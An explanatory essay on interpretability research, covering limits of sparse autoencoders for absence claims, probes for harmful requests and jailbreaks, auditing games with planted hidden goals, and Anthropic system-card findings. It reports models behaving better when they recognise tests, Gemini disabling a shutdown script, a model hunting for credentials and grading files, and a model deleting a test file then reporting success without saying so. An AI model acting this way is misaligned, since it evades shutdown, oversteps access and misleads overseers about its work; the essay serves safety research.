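In 2026, Gröger, Wen and Brbić recalibrated measures of similarity to account for the scale of the models. According to Pierucci and colleagues, they found much weaker evidence that models converge globally, but local neighbourhoods were still similar across models. Gröger, Wen and Brbić called this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. For example, two models might both place Lyon near Grenoble and Geneva but differ in where they place French cities as a group relative to Japanese ones.

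Local agreement is still a substantial finding, because models with unrelated concepts would not show it. But it supports a weaker conclusion than the argument requires, since models that agree about which things are alike might still divide them into different concepts or relate those concepts differently.

### Shared truth or shared data

Even if models converged on exactly the same concepts, those concepts could be wrong. For example, two image classifiers trained on the same anglers' photographs might both rely on fingers to recognize fish.

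The mathematical argument has the same limitation. It assumes that both observers assign the same probabilities to what they might see. If they learn from the same unrepresentative data, they can share a summary that is natural for that data but not for the world. Large language models learn from overlapping collections of text, so they could easily share errors and gaps.

Agreement between image models and language models is somewhat better evidence, since photographs and sentences are different kinds of data. But people choose what to photograph and what to write about, and they often write captions for the photographs. This human influence is less of a concern for the human chess concepts found in AlphaZero's network, since AlphaZero never saw a human game. However, the rules of chess are much simpler than most of what language models have to represent.

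The experiments with known answers also give reasons to doubt that a shared world is enough for models to converge. The taxi networks were all trained on routes through Manhattan, but those trained only on shortest routes handled detours far worse than the one trained on random walks. In the orbit experiment, the number of visible positions determined whether a network represented ellipses or forces more clearly. A supporter of convergence could reply that these were small networks with one task each, and that a model with many tasks would need both descriptions. That reply is reasonable, but convergence would then depend on the range of data and tasks as well as on capability.

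A better test would be to train groups of models on data with different known errors and then look for concepts they still share. For example, one group could learn about fish from anglers' photographs, which often include fingers, and another from underwater film. If both groups formed the same concept of a fish, neither the fingers nor the blue water could easily explain it.

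## What researchers may claim from an incomplete list

Nobody has a complete list of a large model's features, but how much this matters depends on what researchers want to claim:

| Type of claim | Example | What researchers need to have found |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | This feature exists and affects refusals | That feature |
| Coverage of a behaviour | These features explain most refusals | Most of what drives refusals on the stated inputs |
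| Absence | The model has no goal of avoiding shutdown | Nearly everything the model could use to represent or pursue the goal |

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes an example of this difference in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests unexpectedly fell to 0%, but the model had also become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from its activations, it misbehaved about 8% of the time.

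This is good evidence that the direction exists and affects behaviour in tests, but weaker evidence about how much of the improvement came from recognising tests. The true figure could be above 8% if the model also represents tests in other ways, or below it if the subtraction disturbed something else. The original 0% would have been a poor basis for claiming absence.

### The four premises of an absence claim

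Suppose researchers search an SAE's dictionary for a goal of deceiving users and find nothing. To conclude that the model has no such goal, they need four premises:

1. If the model had the goal, it would have a feature for it.
2. The dictionary would contain a latent for that feature.
3. Someone would recognise the latent from its label.
4. The test inputs would activate the latent.

The first premise fails if the model deceives people through many small habits, as discussed earlier under tacit knowledge. The second often fails for rare concepts. In an experiment in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* on artificial data with known features, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance. Real models may be easier or harder to search than this artificial data.

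*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the third premise failing. One latent picked out Italian items almost perfectly, but its automatically generated description was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so someone who searched the descriptions for Italy would have missed it.

The fourth premise is harder to satisfy when models recognise tests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model pursues a goal only when it does not detect a test, the relevant latent might stay inactive throughout the search.

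### Sensitivity and specificity

Medical researchers describe a test's reliability by its sensitivity and specificity, which are also useful for describing a search for concepts. Sensitivity is the chance that the search finds a concept when the model has it, and specificity is the chance that the search doesn't report the concept when the model lacks it.

Individual latents can also have low sensitivity or specificity. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent for the phrase "living room" and measured how well it separated texts with the phrase from texts without it. They used AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5. The latent scored 0.99 in English but only 0.64 when they translated the texts into French. It did not activate on the French phrase, so its sensitivity was poor outside English.

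Another latent separated AI-written text from human text with an AUC of 0.82, but it mostly responded to punctuation. The AI-written texts in that dataset were more likely to end in a full stop. Using the latent to detect AI writing would wrongly flag human texts that also end in one.

Researchers can easily overlook low sensitivity because they label a latent from the texts that activate it. Unless they search separately, they don't see the texts that fit the label but don't activate the latent.

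### What a failed search shows

The four premises determine the search's sensitivity. Suppose their chances of holding are 90%, 65%, 90% and 80%, where each figure assumes that the earlier premises hold. These numbers are invented, but none of them is especially pessimistic. Then

$$0.9 \times 0.65 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 \approx 0.42$$

Suppose the researchers think, before the search, that there is a 10% chance the model has the goal. Among 1,000 such models, 100 would have it. The search would find it in 42 of them and miss it in 58. If there are no false alarms, the search would find nothing in the 900 models without the goal. So of the 958 models where the search finds nothing, 58 would have the goal, or about 6%.

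In general, if $p$ is the initial probability, $s$ the sensitivity and $c$ the specificity, then

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)\,c}$$

With $p = 10\%$ and $c = 1$, this gives:

| Sensitivity | Chance of the goal after a failed search |
|---|---|
| 15% | 8.6% |
| 42% | 6.1% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

The first row is roughly the success rate of the AI agents that used natural language autoencoders to look for a planted motive. One failed attempt by such an agent is very weak evidence that a model has no such motive. Reaching 99% would require each of the four premises to hold with a probability of about 99.75%.

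If the search's specificity were 90% instead of 100%, the chance that a model has the goal after a failed search would rise only from 6.1% to 6.7%. But the search would correctly flag 42 of the 1,000 models and wrongly flag 90, so the chance that a flagged model has the goal would fall from 100% to 32%. Absence claims therefore depend mainly on avoiding misses, and existence claims on avoiding false positives. This is why it matters for existence claims that latents from networks with random weights can get good description scores.

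### Choosing a method to fit the assumption

Researchers' assumptions about the list should affect which method they use:

| Assumption | Suitable method | What they can conclude if they find nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The list is complete | Read every entry | The concept is absent |
| The list is partial, but they can name the concept and collect examples | Train a probe on labelled examples | It depends on how often the probe misses known cases |
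| The list is partial, and they don't know which concept matters | Use an SAE to suggest candidates, then test them | Very little |
| The model's concepts may be unfamiliar or wrong | Test predictions and behaviour under new conditions | Nothing about conditions they didn't test |

The second and third rows correspond to the distinction that Peng and colleagues draw between acting on known concepts and discovering unknown ones. They argue that an unreliable latent does less harm in discovery. For example, researchers might use an SAE to find out which concepts make people click on news headlines. If a latent suggests that headlines about protests get more clicks, the researchers can label the headlines themselves and check, so it doesn't matter if the latent missed half of the protest headlines. If they were using the latent to detect protest headlines, missing half would make it a bad detector.

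"Unknown" here means the researchers could not have said beforehand which concept was relevant, even if the concept itself is familiar. In the headline study, SAEs produced more statistically significant hypotheses than other methods, but nobody knows how many good hypotheses the SAEs missed.

### Probes on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAEs help with detection. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or the names of basketball players, and trained probes mainly on Gemma 2 9B. To build each SAE probe, they chose the latents whose average strength differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128, and trained a classifier on those. They compared these probes with five standard methods that used the original activations.

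The researchers imagined a practitioner who picks whichever method does best on separate validation data, and tested whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the final result. Trying many SAEs and reporting the best test result would have favoured SAEs unfairly. With plenty of data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly.

SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement when the researchers used as few as two training examples, very uneven classes, or datasets in which they had flipped up to half of the labels. They tested these conditions because SAE latents already resemble concepts, which might make SAEs more useful when data is poor. SAE probes also did worse than ordinary probes on most of the eight tasks where the test texts differed from the training texts, for example by being in another language.

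How well SAE probes did depended heavily on what they were compared with. When probes used only the last token of each text, those using SAE latents did better on just 2.2% of datasets. The figure rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use every token, but fell to 8.7% once the researchers gave the ordinary probes a good way to use every token too.

One result was more favourable to SAEs. On a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, a single SAE latent often disagreed with the labels. A vote among three language models suggested that about 25% of the labels were wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, the latent was considerably more accurate than an ordinary probe, probably because the probe had partly learned the labellers' mistakes. But an ordinary probe could also reveal that the dataset had errors, so SAEs weren't needed to discover them.

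### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published similar results in March 2025. They trained probes on one set of requests to detect whether a user wanted help with something harmful. They then tested the probes on different datasets, with jailbreaks (text meant to get around a model's safeguards) that had not appeared in training. Some of the test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

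They expected an SAE probe to generalize well to new kinds of prompt, because a classifier based on a few meaningful concepts should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns. But ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect on both old and new kinds of prompt, and the SAE probes were not. An SAE probe using one latent couldn't fit the training data. SAE probes using about 20 latents could, but did distinctly worse on the new prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

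The comparison slightly favoured ordinary probes, because the team had used SAEs to find and remove accidental patterns from the training data. Smith and colleagues didn't think this one result justified a change of direction. But other groups had also found SAEs disappointing for steering models and removing knowledge from them, and the team decided to lower the priority of SAE research. They still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring unexplained behaviour.

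Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, replied that these experiments test whether classifiers work better when they depend on only a few concepts, not whether an SAE is complete. Even a perfect SAE might not produce sparse probes that generalise better than ordinary ones.

This is a good objection to the sparse-probe results, but it doesn't apply to all of the team's evidence. They also trained ordinary linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions, with no limit on the number of latents, and those probes did significantly worse on the new prompts than probes on the original activations. A perfect dictionary would reproduce the activations exactly, so the two kinds of probe would do equally well. The SAE must therefore have lost information that helps identify harmful requests. The result doesn't show whether that information belonged to a missing "harmful intent" feature or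 to many smaller ones.

Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, answered that the size of the gap suggested the SAEs had not found the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't one of the model's concepts or because the SAEs were poor. A reader in the same discussion as Marks suggested that the model might instead have a concept very close to harmful intent but not identical to it. An SAE that found this concept accurately would perform worse than a probe trained on human labels, even though the SAE would describe the model better. The reader proposed testing whether latents predict the model's own behaviour, such as whether it will refuse.

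### Known concepts without clean examples

Marks guesses that finding unexpected problems accounts for about 35% of interpretability's value. He puts more weight on cases where researchers can name a concept but can't collect data that isolates it. For example, they might want to know whether a model tells people what it thinks is true or what those people already believe. As with the direct translator and the human simulator, both behaviors give the same answers on every question people can check. To train a probe, researchers need labelled examples that separate the two, and there may not be any.

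Marks's evidence comes from a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies and relied partly on their gender. Researchers removed the influence of gender by switching off latents that looked related to it, without needing data that separated gender from profession. Later work showed that simply deleting gendered words also worked well. He accepts that this makes the task less impressive but thinks the argument still holds.

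Another participant doubted that the problem would arise often if researchers put as much effort into creating data as into interpretability. That seems to be the main disagreement. A probe is probably the better tool if people can construct realistic examples of a model deceiving someone. Otherwise, they may have to rely on an SAE whose sensitivity they also can't measure.

### The pragmatic programme

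By December 2025, the DeepMind team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It gave several reasons, including that SAEs' reconstruction error "shows no signs of going away". The team now prefers to choose a practical safety problem, find a measurable task that resembles it, and try the simplest methods first.

For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down, which could have been a sign of self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about whether finishing its assignment or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied. This is strong evidence about the cause of that behaviour, and they got it without any list of features. It doesn't rule out a tendency towards self-preservation in other situations.

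In a 2025 interview, Robert Wiblin reports Neel Nanda's view that the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability is probably dead. *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes Nanda as seeing no realistic prospect of the field providing the "robust guarantees" some people want.

Some critics think the pragmatic approach gives up too much. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that comparing every method with simpler alternatives selects for work that wins the comparison, even if other work would produce more understanding. A comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that nobody could have predicted the uses of the most important scientific breakthroughs, such as Newton's and Darwin's. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports disappointing results but still considers it reasonable to keep working on more ambitious kinds of SAE.

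These are fair reasons to keep funding basic research. But anyone who wants to claim that a network lacks a concept needs the kind of task the pragmatic programme recommends, because researchers can measure a search's sensitivity only when they know the right answer.

### Searching for a planted goal

The auditing game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025 is a task of this kind. They fine-tuned a model to have a hidden goal, then other researchers who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. Google DeepMind describes this as a test of whether people can understand what is happening inside a model, and lists extracting a hidden goal among the successes of SAEs.

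The game is a better test of discovery than most experiments on SAEs, because the searchers can't build a probe for a goal they haven't thought of and the organisers can tell whether an answer is right. But success doesn't show that the searchers needed an SAE. Marks later said that semantic search, which finds passages in the training data by meaning, was a good alternative. He took this as a sign that interpretability was less necessary for such tasks than he had thought.

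A strong absence claim would also require many games. Even if searchers found the planted goal in ten games out of ten, their true success rate could plausibly be as low as 74%, since $0.74^{10} \approx 0.05$. Showing a rate of at least 99% would take about 300 successes in a row. The organisers would also have to include some models without a planted goal, to measure how often searchers report one that isn't there.

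Planted goals may also differ from those that arise in ordinary training. Google DeepMind considers deliberately constructed models artificial enough that their quirks may not generalise. Someone playing an auditing game also has good reason to think there is something to find, so they may search more persistently than someone doing a routine check. A success rate from these games is still much better than a guess, but it may not be the same for a new model.

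### What Anthropic's system cards claim

In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on how it tested the model, Anthropic called its interpretability methods "practical tools for investigating model behavior". This description doesn't imply that the methods find every concept in the model.

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a large search of the model's activations during training. The researchers started with a list of concepts such as deception and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). They identified SAE features for these concepts and added other features they had noticed while reading transcripts. They flagged transcripts in which a feature was unusually active, then reviewed the most concerning groups by hand. In one transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature became active while the model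 searched for files that might show how its work would be scored.

These are existence claims, and readers can compare the feature's label with what the model did. The search is much less informative about transcripts it didn't flag, because it covered only concepts that the researchers had listed or noticed and that the SAE had learned.

Anthropic also tested some features by steering, and one result shows why a label isn't enough. An "unsafe and risky code" feature was active while the model searched for login credentials it hadn't been given. Strengthening the feature made the model more likely to refuse to continue. Weakening it also reduced the searching, but by making the model pursue the task in ordinary ways. Anthropic thinks the feature represents both the risky action and something like disapproval of it. Someone who saw only that the feature was active couldn't tell whether the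 model was about to break a rule or to stop.

### A feature that the SAE did not find

The same card contains a real example of a search that found nothing. The model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and later reported success without mentioning the deletion. The model's own text never mentioned grading, but the activation verbalizer's descriptions of its activations did at about 10% of tokens, including a worry about being "penalized for deleting tests".

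Anthropic's researchers found SAE features for knowingly breaking rules, but none for awareness of a grader. They suspected a shortcoming in the SAE, perhaps that it was too small, and did not conclude that the model lacked the concept.

This conclusion is reasonable but not certain. The prompt said that most of the model's reward depended on the failing tests, so a verbalizer could have guessed that grading was relevant. Anthropic treats consistent mentions of a concept, especially across several tokens, as "solid evidence", but a verbalizer can repeat a mistaken guess. Anthropic says it did not test whether awareness of the grader affected the model's behavior.

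It used more than one method to measure evaluation awareness as well. After removing test conversations that openly mentioned evaluation, it classified the model's turns:

| Signs of evaluation awareness | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Ambiguous | 9.4% |
| Present | 7.6% |

The verbalizer's descriptions suggested awareness in only seven of about 2,700 turns of ordinary coding work at Anthropic, so false alarms seem rare in such work. Anthropic warns that they could be more common in high-stakes conversations. A separate probe for evaluation awareness was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer, and Anthropic was more confident about transcripts that both methods flagged. Saying that 83% of turns showed no signs of awareness is more careful than saying that the model was unaware in those turns. Many of the card's experiments used early versions of the model, which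 Anthropic says may not represent the final one.

### Claims about misalignment that nobody has found

Anthropic makes a much broader absence claim in its *Risk Report*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, states that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". It bases this on four supporting claims:

| Basis for the claim | How likely Anthropic considers such misalignment |
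|---|---|
| Experience with earlier models | Unlikely |
| Experience with training designed to be adversarial | Somewhat unlikely |
| The training of these particular models | Somewhat unlikely |
| Anthropic's alignment assessment | Unlikely |

Interpretability has been part of the alignment assessment in Anthropic's system cards, so it probably contributes mainly to the last row.

The overall conclusion is stated with more confidence than any of the claims supporting it, which can be justified if those claims provide separate evidence. In the earlier example, one failed search with 42% sensitivity reduced the chance of a hidden goal from 10% to 6%. Four such searches with independent errors would reduce it to about 1.2%. If all four missed the same kinds of goals, the last three would add almost no evidence.

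*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* criticizes an earlier assessment because many of the evaluators came from the same model family as the model they were assessing, so their agreement might reflect shared assumptions. It argues that some conclusions were more confident than the methods justified, not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

The fourth premise of the absence claim is also easier to satisfy when the claim is limited to "pervasive" misalignment, because a model that was misaligned in nearly every situation would probably reveal it on ordinary test inputs. Anthropic makes a weaker claim about misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. It argues that the expected harm is low and that other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe, but it doesn't claim that such misalignment is absent. It acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes,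 and that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 said that the model "shows no new concerning alignment properties" compared with Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk Anthropic had judged to be very low. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept that rating. Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty, which came from what models had done in incidents during cybersecurity evaluations and not from a newly discovered feature.
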